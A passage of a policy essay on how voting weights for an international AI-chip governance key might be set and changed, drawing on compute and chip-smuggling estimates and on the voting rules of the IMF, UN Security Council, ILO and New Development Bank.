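Compute changes quickly, which is a problem for any formula that includes it. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the past twelve months make up about 60 percent of all the compute ever sold, and a state's share depends mostly on what it bought recently. Factory capacity changes more slowly. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook* forecasts that the world's capacity for 300-millimeter wafers, the size used for advanced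 chips, will grow by 7 or 8 percent a year through 2029. Averaging compute over several years would prevent one large purchase from shifting the votes.

The formula's result also doesn't take effect automatically unless the founders have agreed to that in advance. Otherwise, changing the weights requires an amendment, and B still has the 25 percent it needs to block one.

### Incentives to build, overstate and hide

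Attaching votes to factories would give governments one more reason to subsidize them. If the formula counted capacity, even idle plants would earn votes, whereas counting finished chips would avoid this. In 2024 mainland China had 21 percent of foundry capacity but only 5 percent of wafer demand, and SemiWiki notes that its plants' utilization rate was below the world average. China had industrial reasons for this, but its case shows how far capacity can exceed use.

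A state could buy compute more quickly. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia adds 23 million by the end of the year. As a rough illustration, if the group's total were 38 million, D would have to add about 820,000 H100-equivalents, or some 330,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, to raise its share of compute from 5 percent to 7. That would gain it one point of weight under the averaging formula. At around $40,000 each, the B300s would cost $13 billion, without buildings or electricity.

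This is a lot for one point, but the world's yearly spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI. D could get private companies to pay by offering them cheap land and power. It would not need the full point, since any increase above its 15 percent would give it a veto over amendments. D would have to keep attracting chips to hold that veto, since its share would shrink as the others expanded.

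Exaggerating its compute would cost a state less than buying more. By July 2026, the Chinese AI developer Z.ai had reportedly finished a 1-gigawatt data center with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it (James 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the operating buildings at Horinger have 170 megawatts for computing, and Cottier and Bye know of no Chinese site likely to be much larger. Both accounts could be true if most of the gigawatt site was still empty. If votes depended on power capacity, China's government would want the whole gigawatt to count.

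Published rankings can also be very wrong. A ranking on the data-graphics site Voronoi lists 79 million H100-equivalents across ten countries, including 2.4 million in France. The ten-country total is about five times Epoch AI's total for the whole world in January 2026.

States are more likely to disagree in good faith about stored chips. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so this stockpile would equal seven Horingers. A treaty would have to specify whether chips in a warehouse count as part of the installed base, and which state gets the votes for them.

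States may have stronger reasons to hide compute than to exaggerate it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a far lower official count of 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision for June 2025, about as much as 800,000 H100s, with a forecast of 1,037 exaflops for the end of the year. The two totals may not cover the same machines, but operators of smuggled chips would have an obvious reason not to report them. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because so little information is public.

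Votes would reward a government for declaring its chips, but the reward would be tiny. A cluster the size of Horinger is about 0.2 percent of 38 million H100-equivalents, so declaring it would add about a tenth of a percentage point to a state's weight under the averaging formula. A government that wanted a secret cluster outside the common rules would be unlikely to declare it for so small a gain.

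### What inspectors could check today

Horinger shows how much outsiders can learn about a site without access. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimated how much heat they could remove, and derived the power available to the computers inside. Colored "ghosts" around the cooling fans in one image indicated that the fans were turning. Satellite images can't show which chips are in the racks, so Cottier and Bye inferred the models from Huawei's sales at the time each building opened, assuming a four-month delay. Their 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. That range is narrow enough to show that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2, but much too wide to decide whether a state has 15 or 16 percent of the votes.

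Electricity meters could narrow the range if the host cooperated. Ansari considers power monitoring ready to deploy for rough detection, but notes that it cannot distinguish AI training from uses such as climate simulation and that nobody has published its error rates. Meters on the chips, which would count operations directly, still require research and development. Ansari adds that the compute rules the European Union and the United States have adopted so far relied on figures reported by the companies, with no independent technical check.

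Trade records can expose false reports because two countries record the same shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* considers the gap consistent with smuggling. However, customs categories are too broad to separate AI accelerators from ordinary processors and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*. Investigators sometimes need other documents. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) combined Chinese government records with trade and corporate data to trace restricted chips through universities and Southeast Asian transit points.

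Factories are easier to find than chips, but their output is hard to verify from outside. ASML knows where it has sold its EUV machines, so inspectors could start with its list of EUV customers. But they would miss SMIC, which makes its most advanced chips with older lithography machines because export controls keep it from buying EUV machines. The production oversight that Aarne and Petrie propose would solve much of this problem, because the representatives at the plants could count the finished devices as they left.

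For this reason the founders might count only chips that carry the shared key. Each would have an entry in Aarne and Petrie's proposed registry from the day it left the factory, and a state claiming votes for a chip could be required to show that the chip was running on its territory. Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American policymakers are already interested in methods for confirming where a chip is, as a way to detect smuggling. But the count would leave out all the chips made before the key existed. Replacing those would take years, so the first weights would have to rest on estimates like the one for Horinger.

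## Why has the IMF not realigned its quotas?

In the last example, founder B can keep 25 percent of the votes even after its share of chip production has fallen by almost half, because nobody can pass new weights without B. The IMF, which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, has the same difficulty. Its members agreed in 2008 on a formula for how large each member's share should be, and by that formula, China's share should now be more than twice what it is. Yet the last reweighting, which the IMF calls a realignment, took effect in January 2016.

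### What a quota does

Each IMF member has a quota, a sum measured in special drawing rights (SDRs), the IMF's unit of account. The quota determines how much the member must pay into the IMF and most of its votes, and it guides how much the member may borrow. SDRs are also a reserve asset, which the IMF sometimes creates and distributes to members in proportion to their quotas. The IMF (2026) lists these four uses of quotas in the preamble to a set of reform principles.

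A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, puts Ethiopia's quota at 300.7 million SDRs and its votes at 4,459, so 3,007 votes come from the quota and 1,452 are basic votes. Basic votes increase the voting share of small members and reduce that of large ones. Ethiopia has 0.06 percent of the quotas but 0.09 percent of the votes. The United States has 17.4 percent of the quotas and 16.5 percent of the votes.

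Each IMF member once had a fixed 250 basic votes. As quotas grew, basic votes fell from about 11 percent of all votes to about 2 percent, although nobody had voted to reduce their share. An amendment that took effect in 2011 set them at 5.502 percent of the total, so their number now grows with the quotas. If the founders of a chip key want to divide some votes equally among members, as in one of the formulas compared earlier, they would do better to set those votes as a percentage of the total from the start.

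### What the 2008 formula measures

The formula is a weighted average of a member's share of four world totals:

- GDP has a weight of 50 percent. It is a three-year average that combines GDP at market exchange rates (60 percent) with GDP at purchasing power parity (40 percent), which adjusts for differences in prices.
- Openness has a weight of 30 percent. It adds up a country's payments to and receipts from the rest of the world, mainly for trade and investment income, over five years.
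- Variability has a weight of 15 percent. It measures how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate, as a sign that it may need to borrow.
- Reserves have a weight of 5 percent. They are the foreign currency and other assets a government could use to support others.

IMF staff raise each country's average to the power of 0.95 and rescale the shares to add up to 100 percent. This favors small members, because a country whose average is 16 times another's ends up with a share only about 14 times as large.

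Based on data from the early 2020s, the formula gives the United States about 15 percent of total quotas and China about 14 percent. China's actual share is 6.40 percent, slightly less than Japan's 6.47. Japan, France and the United Kingdom would lose quota share, and Germany would lose a little. India, now at 2.75 percent, would gain share, but much less than China.

Each component of the quota formula benefits different countries. The United States has roughly 26 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates but about 15 percent at purchasing power parity, while India's share rises from about 4 percent to about 8. Openness helps European countries, because a sale from France to Germany counts as foreign trade and a sale from Texas to California does not.

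The formula also threatens the American veto. Changing quotas takes 85 percent of the votes, so the United States needs more than 15 percent to block a change. Because of the basic votes, this requires about 15.8 percent of the quotas. The formula would give the United States 15 percent of the quotas and therefore about 14.2 percent of the votes, too few to block a change alone. Even if only China's quota rose, to 14 percent of the total, and all other quotas stayed the same size, the United States would have just 15.2 percent of the votes. A modest increase for India and a few others could then end the veto.

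The United States is therefore in the same position as founder C, which could accept F's entry but not G's. It could agree to a small realignment and lose little, but a complete one would end its power to block the next one.

### How four-fifths became 85 percent

The IMF's original Articles of Agreement, drafted in 1944, required 80 percent of the total voting power for any change in quotas. The United States had about a third of the votes when the IMF began, enough to block any change by itself. The First Amendment to the Articles, in force from July 1969, raised the requirement to 85 percent for changes resulting from a general review of quotas and left it at 80 percent for other changes. The Second Amendment, in force from April 1978, extended the 85 percent requirement to all quota changes.

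The United States held about 22 percent of the votes in 1969. In 1978, new quotas that took effect with the Second Amendment reduced its share to just below 20 percent. The United States would have lost its veto under the old majority rule, but the higher majority preserved it.

In 1969, however, the United States did not need the higher quorum, since it could still block an 80 percent majority by itself. The main beneficiaries were the six members of the European Economic Community, which together had about 16.5 percent of the votes. That was too little to block an 80 percent majority but enough to block an 85 percent one. Nine years later, the higher quorum also preserved the US veto. A founder of a chip key that proposes a higher amendment quorum could likewise find allies among states that would gain a veto from it.

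Other groups can block a change today. The quota shares listed in the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) imply that Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands together have 15.1 percent of the votes, just enough for a veto. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the original members of the BRICS group, fall just short with 14.2 percent. With Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which joined the group later, they have nearly 17 percent. But a veto is of limited use to countries that want more votes, because blocking a reform leaves the old quotas in force.

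### Each member's consent

Even when 85 percent of the votes approve new quotas, the Articles require a member's consent before its own quota can change. This protects the amount of the quota but not its percentage of the total, so a member's share can still fall without its consent, as A's did in the earlier example although A kept its 30 votes.

The members closed this gap when they approved the latest quota increase in December 2023. Their resolution offered every member a 50 percent larger quota, but no member would receive it until members with at least 85 percent of all quotas had consented. The IMF also has standing credit lines from 40 lenders, the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), which were to shrink as the quotas grew. Lenders with at least 90 percent of those credit lines had to agree to the reduction too.

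By October 29, 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent of the quotas had consented. The remaining 59 members held 27.22 percent, including 17.4 percent held by the United States. Without American consent, the total could not have passed 83 percent even if the other 58 had all agreed, and three of them, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela, were unable to consent at that stage. American consent alone would have raised the total to about 90 percent. The credit lines also needed American agreement. Lenders with 83.90 percent had agreed, and almost all of the remaining 16.10 percent was American.

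Without the 85 percent condition, each increase could have taken effect as soon as the member had consented and paid. In October 2025 the 132 members would have had quotas 50 percent larger, while the American quota stayed the same. That works out to 12.8 percent of the quotas and about 12.1 percent of the votes for the United States, too few for a veto. Congress would have had a strong reason to act quickly, whereas under the actual resolution the United States loses no votes by waiting.

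The Articles require an 85 percent vote to change quotas. They do not require the further consent of members with 85 percent of the quotas, a condition the members chose for this increase. The increase agreed in 2010 needed consent from members with only 70 percent of the quotas. The lower threshold did not speed things up, because the members had tied that increase to an amendment of the Articles, which itself needed 85 percent of the votes.

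### Approval by Congress

American law forbids the administration to consent to a change in the US quota without authorization from Congress, so an administration that negotiates a reform cannot promise that the United States will carry it out. Other countries have approval procedures too, but only the American one can block a quota increase by itself.

The 2010 reform, which came out of the 14th general review, shows how long realignment can take. Members agreed to double total quotas and to shift more than six percentage points of quota share to underrepresented members and fast-growing economies. China's share would rise from 4.0 percent to 6.4 percent, while the United States would lose only about a quarter of a percentage point and keep its veto. The Obama administration had helped negotiate the deal, but Congress did not approve it for five years.

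The IMF kept the offer open by extending the deadline for members to consent to their quota increases. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, dated December 17, 2015, proposed another six months. The US Congress approved the reform the next day as part of a large spending bill, and the new quotas took effect in January 2016. Two members had still not consented to their own increases in October 2025, and each new extension also gives them more time.

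The reform took effect despite the delay, and the IMF has realigned its quotas more than once. The 2008 reform completed a program on representation that members had begun in 2006, when the IMF was making few loans and had ample money. By 2010, because of the global financial crisis, the IMF needed much more money and countries such as China had it, so the overrepresented members had something to gain from a deal with unequal quota increases.

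| Round | Agreed | In force | Overall increase | Effect on relative shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 reform | April 2008 | March 2011 | About 10% | Increases for 54 members |
| 14th review | December 2010 | January 2016 | 100% | More than 6 points moved |
| 15th review | February 2020 | – | None | None |
| 16th review | December 2023 | Awaiting consents in October 2026 | 50% | None |

### An equal increase for everyone

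The IMF must hold a general review of quotas at least every five years. The 15th review ended in February 2020 without an increase because the United States did not support one. In October 2023, the members' ministers and central bank governors met in Marrakesh to settle the terms of the 16th.

IMF members agreed to raise the Fund's permanent resources without changing anyone's share. According to a report by the Philippine news site Context.ph, the IMF's Executive Board sent the governors a proposal to raise each member's quota by 50 percent. The US Treasury had publicly favored such an increase. Total quotas would rise from about 476 billion SDRs to about 715 billion. Voting shares stay the same because basic votes grow in step with quotas. Similarly, if the five chip founders each received 50 percent more votes, A would go from 30 votes out of 100 to 45 out of 150, which is still 30 percent.

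African countries did win a concession in Marrakesh. The Express Tribune's *IMF agrees funding boost, extra Africa board seat* reports that the Executive Board, which runs the IMF's daily business, would grow from 24 members to 25 to give sub-Saharan Africa a third seat. An extra seat gives a region another representative but no more votes, so no member had to give up any of its own share.

The members could have shifted votes without ending the American veto by dividing the same increase differently. If they had distributed all of it according to the 2008 formula, China would have received about 14 percent of the new quotas and reached 8.9 percent of the total. The United States would have ended with about 16.6 percent of the quotas and 15.7 percent of the votes. Every member's quota would still have grown, though France and the United Kingdom would have lost some of their share. They would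 have lost far less than if the formula had set their entire quotas. The decimals are approximate because they come from the rounded formula shares given above.

Quota shares are easiest to realign during an overall increase, because some members can gain share without cutting any other member's quota. By raising every quota by the same 50 percent, the members passed up a good opportunity to realign, and the IMF may not need another increase for years.

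### Four more extensions

The first deadline for consents was November 15, 2024. A month earlier, the Bretton Woods Project (2024), a British organization that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, warned that the United States might miss it. On November 8 the IMF's Executive Board extended the deadline to May 15, 2025. In May 2025 the IMF extended it again, to November 15, and its staff then proposed an extension to May 2026.

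The United States still had not ratified the increase by April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026). The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records that on May 8 the Board moved the deadline to November 15, 2026. In mid-October the United States still had not approved the increase. It is unclear what the Board decided at the November deadline, but it had extended every earlier one.

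The Executive Board can easily pass an extension because it needs only a majority of the votes cast. Extensions keep the agreement from lapsing, but they also mean a member that delays never has to choose between accepting the deal and losing it.

The IMF can put off realigning its quotas because it can also lend borrowed money. In October 2025, its staff described it as "adequately resourced at the current juncture". Besides the NAB, it borrows under bilateral agreements with individual lenders, which it had arranged to extend until the quota increase took effect. By late October, lenders with about 86 percent of the bilateral commitments had completed the extension. Six others had not, which temporarily reduced the IMF's lending capacity by about 2 percent. Most of the extended agreements end in December 2027 at the latest, so the pressure to settle the quotas may rise as that date approaches.

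### The June 2025 target and the Diriyah principles

When the members approved the equal increase, they postponed realignment to the 17th review and asked the Executive Board to develop possible approaches, including a new quota formula, by June 2025. The International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), the ministers and central bank governors who guide the IMF's work, repeated that deadline in October 2024, as the Bretton Woods Project noted.

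In April 2025, two months before the target date for developing approaches to realignment, a statement named after Diriyah in Saudi Arabia set an easier task. It called for progress in stages and asked the Board first to write general principles for later talks. The IMFC (2025) set a deadline of spring 2026 for these principles. The Board finished them on time in April 2026, ten months after the target date for the approaches themselves.

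None of the eight Diriyah Guiding Principles contains a formula, a target share or a date. The preamble acknowledges that members disagree on whether the 2008 formula still meets the criteria behind it. Under those criteria, a formula should be simple and transparent, suit the different functions of quotas, produce broadly acceptable results and use good, widely available data. The members agreed to work on a new formula.

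Under the fifth principle, realignment should make shares better reflect members' positions in the world economy, while the poorest members keep their shares. Changes should come regularly and on time, but no single review should cause "excessive change" in any member's share, up or down. Formulas should guide the result "in conjunction with other considerations".

China can cite the principle's reference to the world economy to argue for a larger share, and an overrepresented member can call a large loss excessive, because the principle doesn't define the word. If it meant a change of more than one percentage point per review, for example, China would need eight reviews to get from 6.4 percent to 14, or about 40 years at the usual five-year interval.

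Under the eighth principle, all members should carry out agreed reforms in a timely manner. This applies to the 16th review, but there is no penalty for members that don't comply. The IMFC endorsed the principles in April 2026 and said in the same paragraph that it looked forward to completing the approvals "with no further delay", nearly the same words it had used six months earlier.

### What the members want

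China wants more votes and a timetable. The Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 reports in *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议* (2026) that China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, spoke at the IMFC meeting in Bangkok in October 2026. He urged members that had not completed the 16th review to do so soon and called for quick agreement on a new formula, with a clear timetable and roadmap. Developing countries have made a similar case at the World Bank, where the G-24's *Intergovernmental Group of Twenty-Four on International Monetary Affairs and Development* (2026) reaffirms the group's support for a "dynamic formula".

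The United States also says it wants a new formula. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) summarizes a statement that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent released two days before the Bangkok meeting. Bessent said the administration was working to get Congress to approve the 16th review and that any realignment should reflect members' relative position in the world economy. But he also said the IMF has enough resources and that future reviews should depend on whether it needs more.

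This last condition could matter more than the support for a new formula. If the IMF has enough money, a review based on need would end without an increase, as in 2020, leaving no new quotas to distribute unequally. The fifth Diriyah principle, which Bessent cited, covers both whether the IMF's resources are adequate and how shares are distributed, and China emphasizes the distribution.

The United States and China may also want different formulas. The United States could gain from a formula based almost entirely on GDP at market exchange rates, and it might keep its veto for a long time. China, with about 17 percent of world GDP by that measure, would gain too. The losses would fall mainly on European countries with a lot of foreign trade. The two largest economies could conceivably agree on such a formula, but it would still need 85 percent of the votes, and the Europeans have enough votes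 to block it.

Some overrepresented members accept that their shares will have to fall. At the Marrakesh meetings, François Villeroy de Galhau, then governor of France's central bank, called a revision of the quotas inevitable at some point. He added that the countries that benefit, including China, would have to accept "common rules of the game", according to The Express Tribune. Tying votes to good conduct in this way can be reasonable, but it also gives the members that set the conditions a reason to postpone the change for as long as someone can dispute whether China has met them.

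Japan has long argued that members who lend the IMF more than they have to should get credit for it in their quotas. The Diriyah preamble mentions voluntary contributions, and the second principle links representation to members' "effective support" for the IMF. The next table compares quota shares with shares of the two kinds of lending in October 2025. A dash means no extended bilateral agreement was in effect.

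| Member | Quotas (%) | NAB credit lines (%) | Bilateral loans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4 | 15.5 | – |
| Japan | 6.47 | 18.39 | 13.29 |
| China | 6.40 | 8.70 | 10.91 |
| Germany | 5.59 | 7.07 | 10.70 |
| France | 4.23 | 5.20 | 8.09 |
| United Kingdom | 4.23 | 5.20 | 2.77 |
| India | 2.75 | 2.44 | – |

Japan would gain the most if credit lines counted toward quotas, since it provides more credit this way than the United States. China would also gain, because it lends well above its quota, but India would not. Emerging economies therefore have no common interest in this question, although they agree that the present distribution is out of date.

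Another drawback of counting voluntary lending in the formula is that China could fairly object if its rivals earned votes by lending while the quota rules prevented it from raising its own quota, which members pay into the IMF permanently. Rich members might also be tempted to buy votes with credit lines that the IMF might never use. For a chip key, the nearest equivalent would be giving votes to states that pay for inspections or for the chip registry, which would raise the same suspicion that votes were being bought.

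### What applies to a chip key

The most obvious difference between the IMF and a chip key is that the key needs no paid-in capital. Its holders could create new votes at any time without legislators having to approve a payment, and holding more votes would not entitle a state to borrow anything. The drafters could also choose a formula that measures one thing well, whereas the IMF's formula has to roughly measure who can pay, who may need help and who should decide.

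However, money also gives IMF members a reason to negotiate. They periodically need a larger fund, and those who want more votes can offer to pay for it. Members agreed to the 2010 realignment under these conditions, but not the 2008 one. The holders of a chip key would have no similar need, so the founding treaty would have to set dates for reviewing the voting weights. The IMF's experience suggests that dates alone achieve little, since its members have held regular reviews and two in a row still ended without any realignment.

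The lesson from the voting rule, by contrast, applies directly. A formula that only guides negotiators changes no voting shares until a supermajority agrees, and the members that would lose share can be part of the minority that blocks it. Neither this problem nor that of deadlines a simple majority can extend depends on money. If the founders' treaty made new weights conditional on ratification by holders of 85 percent of the old weight, A, B or C could delay them indefinitely by not ratifying, without having to defend an open veto.

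It is harder to say whether national legislatures would be as slow to approve a change in chip votes. The change would cost taxpayers nothing, but it would reduce a state's control over hardware that its companies and armed forces use. American legislators delayed the 2010 reform for five years when it reduced the US voting share by a quarter of a percentage point, and they might well resist losing control over chips even more. The founders could ask each legislature to approve a method for changing the voting weights when it approves the treaty, so that governments would not need its permission for each change.

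The IMF has found it much easier to admit members than to realign quotas. Liechtenstein became its 191st member in October 2024, while the 16th quota review was still waiting for members' consent. An admission takes only a majority of the votes cast, and a country with such a small quota barely dilutes the other members' shares. This supports the earlier finding from the International Energy Agency that existing members resist large applicants more than small ones. Liechtenstein's admission provides little evidence of how the founders would respond to F, which asks for 20 percent.

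Chip production also changes faster than the world economy. China's share of world GDP took decades to outgrow its quota, but sales of AI computing power grow so quickly that a state's share of compute could change as much between two five-year reviews. If a reform were delayed as long as the 2010 one was, the holders' voting weights would be based on chips that hardly anyone still used.

An underweighted member would have more leverage in a chip arrangement than at the IMF. China has stayed in the IMF with less than half its calculated share, and even if it left, the IMF could go on lending. A chip producer that left could undermine the common rules with its own chips. The overrepresented founders would risk more by refusing a reweighting than France or the United States does at the IMF. They might still refuse if they expected the producer to stay, or if they thought a veto was worth the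 risk.

Finally, the old weights are harder to escape at the IMF than they would be under a group key. Members with 84 percent of the votes cannot give themselves larger quotas, because the IMF's staff record the quotas and count the votes. In a group-key design with a signing quorum of 70 percent, a coalition that met the quorum could reshare the key and ignore the treaty. This might lead an overrepresented founder to compromise early, or it might lead the founder to insist on a key list and separate root keys, which would make its veto as secure as the American veto at the IMF.

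## How else do founders keep their weight, and what can outsiders do?

The United States would lose its veto at the IMF if its share of the votes fell too far. Founders of other organizations have written protections that are harder to remove by diluting their votes.

### A veto that belongs to named states

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, two-thirds of the General Assembly's members must vote for an amendment. Two-thirds of all member states must then ratify it, including the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Ratification is slow even for a popular amendment because it is a domestic process in each country, as Global Issues' *UN Charter* (2024) points out.

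The rule has not prevented all change. The first amendments, adopted on December 17, 1963, came into force on August 31, 1965 (United Nations, 1966). One of them enlarged the Security Council from 11 members to 15. Of the five permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taipei, had voted for the larger Council. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained, but all five ratified it within two years.

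The four new seats went to elected members, who serve two-year terms and have no veto. The majority needed for a decision rose from seven votes to nine, which slightly reduced the five permanent members' influence as a group. When all five agreed, they now needed the support of four of the ten elected members, up from two of six. But the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* confirms that substantive decisions still required the agreement of all five, so each kept its veto.

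Refusal would also have risked alienating the newly independent states, whose support both sides in the Cold War wanted. These former colonies were the main reason the UN had grown from 51 members to 113. Many states stood to benefit from the enlargement, since any of them could hope to win an elected seat.

A dispute over who represented China delayed the enlargement. From 1956 to 1963, the Soviet Union opposed any amendment of the UN Charter while Beijing was excluded. After the enlargement took effect, the Soviet government still called Taipei's ratification illegal. A chip key that gave Taiwan a share could face a similar dispute, which could delay changes unrelated to Taiwan.

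The Security Council has not grown since. Later Charter amendments, in force in 1968 and 1973, dealt with the procedure for calling a review conference and the size of the Economic and Social Council. Most proposals for the Security Council now include new permanent seats, which would permanently disadvantage the states that don't get one. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan have campaigned together for such seats, while Italy, Pakistan and others oppose them. African governments want permanent seats with a veto for their continent. The five permanent members have rarely had to defend their position openly, because the other states have not agreed on a plan.

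A chip key could do the same by requiring A, B and C to approve every amendment, whatever their weights. C could then admit G without losing its veto, so it would have one less reason to refuse. A key-list chip could check for these three signatures as well as adding up the weights.

Named approvers would therefore make it easier to admit small holders but harder to rebalance power later. In the example where B's share of chip production falls from 45 percent to 25, B would keep its veto even if its share later fell to zero. F could become the largest producer and still need B's signature to become an approver.

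### A privileged group whose members can change

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, reserves seats for important economies without naming them in its constitution. *Statuut van de Internationale Arbeidsorganisatie* (1987), published in the official Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, prints the rules in force in 1986 beside an amendment adopted that year. Before the amendment, the ILO's Governing Body has 56 members, of whom 28 represent governments and the rest represent employers and workers. Ten "Members of chief industrial importance" each appoint one government representative, and the other member states elect the remaining 18.

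The 1986 amendment would abolish the ten reserved seats. Governments would hold 56 of the Governing Body's 112 seats, and 54 of those 56 would be divided among four regions. The formula for dividing them would give equal weight to a region's number of states, its population and its economic activity, but no region could have fewer than 12 seats or more than 15. At first Africa would have 13 seats and the Americas 12, while Asia and Europe would take turns holding 15 and 14.

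The amendment takes effect only if two-thirds of the ILO's members ratify it, including at least five of the ten that hold the reserved seats. No single state can block it, but any six of the ten can by not ratifying. By 2021, only two of the ten, India and Italy, had ratified. Ratification was still incomplete in spring 2026, when the Governing Body took note of another update, according to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026).

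The list of ten is easier to change than the rule. The Governing Body determines "as occasion requires" which members are of chief industrial importance, after an impartial committee considers the question. A state that objects can appeal to the ILO's annual conference, but the new list applies in the meantime. In spring 2026 the Governing Body decided to determine the list again, with a committee of experts, and scheduled the decision for November.

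Such a determination can replace a declining industrial power with a rising one, but it leaves the privilege in place. It could even set back the 1986 amendment, because the number of ratifications from the ten would fall if a state that had ratified lost its place to one that had not.

The founders of a chip key could likewise reserve special powers for whichever three states produce the most chips at the time, and require two of the three to approve any amendment. No single state would then have a veto, and B would lose its special status once three other states made more chips. But chips cannot determine on their own which states are the largest producers, so the holders would have to sign a new list, and B might be able to block it under the old one. The ILO avoids this problem by letting a new list take effect during an appeal. For a chip key to do the same, its drafters would have to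 make sure that the chips accepted a new list without the signature of the state losing its place.

### A minimum for founders and a ceiling for newcomers

Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the original BRICS members, signed the agreement for the New Development Bank in July 2014 and protected their position in the bank against later members. They had long asked for more votes at the IMF and the World Bank, and the IMF's 2010 reform was still waiting for the US Congress when they signed.

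The New Development Bank's *Terms, Conditions and Procedures for the Admission of New Members* (2017) quotes the founding agreement's limits on voting shares. The founders together must hold at least 55 percent of the votes. No other member may hold more than 7 percent, and non-borrowing countries together may hold no more than 20 percent. An increase in any member's capital that would break one of these limits does not take effect, and every member waives in advance the right to subscribe to it.

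Admitting a member requires a special majority of four of the five founders and two-thirds of all votes. Any two founders can therefore keep an applicant out, however few votes they have, but one founder cannot do so by this rule alone. If the founders' share ever fell to its minimum of 55 percent, they would need almost 12 percentage points from newcomers to admit anyone, so the newcomers could jointly veto further admissions.

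The next table applies the bank's limits to the five illustrative chip founders, whose weights shrink in proportion as others join.

| Founder | At the founding (%) | With three newcomers at 7% each | With four newcomers at 7% each | With all founders at the 55% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 16.5 |
| B | 25 | 19.75 | 18 | 13.75 |
| C | 20 | 15.8 | 14.4 | 11 |
| D | 15 | 11.85 | 10.8 | 8.25 |
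| E | 10 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Can block an amendment alone (quorum 85) | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B | A |

The minimum protects the founders as a group, but C could still lose its veto when the fourth newcomer joins. The group would also be weaker than the founders of the bank, where 55 percent is enough to win most ordinary decisions because they take a simple majority. With a signing quorum of 70 percent, chip founders who held 55 percent could block any update but would need other members' votes to pass one. They would need a guaranteed 70 percent to keep full control.

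The ceiling would do more to keep F out than the minimum would. F and G wanted 20 and 10 percent. Granting both requests would leave the founders with 72 percent, well above their minimum, but a 7 percent ceiling would rule out both. A country that wants to borrow may accept a small share in exchange for loans, whereas F would have to put its own factories under rules it could hardly influence.

On key-list chips, the permanent start-up code could enforce both limits by adding up the founders' weights and checking each newcomer's weight. This protection would be much stronger than a treaty clause, because governments can amend a treaty by unanimous agreement but could not change the code on chips already in use.

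The New Development Bank has grown slowly. Its member list shows that Bangladesh and the United Arab Emirates joined in 2021, Egypt in 2023 and Algeria in 2025. Uzbekistan became the tenth member on June 5, 2026 (New Development Bank, 2026). These countries took small stakes, so the founders remain far above their guaranteed minimum.

Some of the delay comes from the applicants. *Colombia's Law to Join the BRICS Bank Died in Congress* (Martínez, 2026) reports that Uruguay has been waiting to join the BRICS bank since 2021. Colombia applied in May 2025, and the bank's governors admitted it within about two months. But Colombia's Congress never voted on the bill required for membership, and a new government abandoned the plan in November 2026, according to *Colombia drops its bid to join the BRICS bank* (MercoPress, 2026). If a state's legislature delays its entry to a chip key, the terms it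 negotiated could stop matching its chip industry before it joins.

### Blocking a chip key without using a vote

Founders of a chip key could resist change in other ways, whatever the treaty said about votes. The ways described here are inferences from the proposed designs, because no shared key exists.

A founder could withhold its signature from an unrelated update until the others dropped a plan to admit F. This works best if the update is urgent, such as a fix for a security flaw. The threat is stronger when firmware expires. Aarne and Petrie note that letting some of the approvers extend the current version helps little in a very small group. If two of three approvers must sign an extension, any two can refuse together and make demands of the third.

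Founders could also keep the old key shares they had promised to erase and use them to sign without the newcomer, F. They might never need to, because F would have less reason to insist on its rights if it suspected the others could sign without it.

Control of the factories matters most when the chips store a list of holders that the makers install during assembly. If a founder that hosted the assembly plants opposed F's admission, it could delay the change in production while claiming technical problems. New chips would leave the plant with the old list and not count F's signature until someone updated them. Chips sold in the past year make up more than half of all AI computing power, so even a year's delay could matter a great deal.

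The production oversight that Aarne and Petrie propose would make such a delay harder to disguise. They suggest placing representatives at the plants, sending finished guarantee processors to randomly chosen testing facilities, and distributing devices randomly among customers. They also consider locking manufacturing machines so that they need authorization from the international body to produce any other design. If changing the list counted as a change of design, whoever controlled that authorization could hold up F's entry too. F would be safer if the inspectors could verify and report the list but could not stop the production line.

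### Why the World Bank has moved more readily than the IMF

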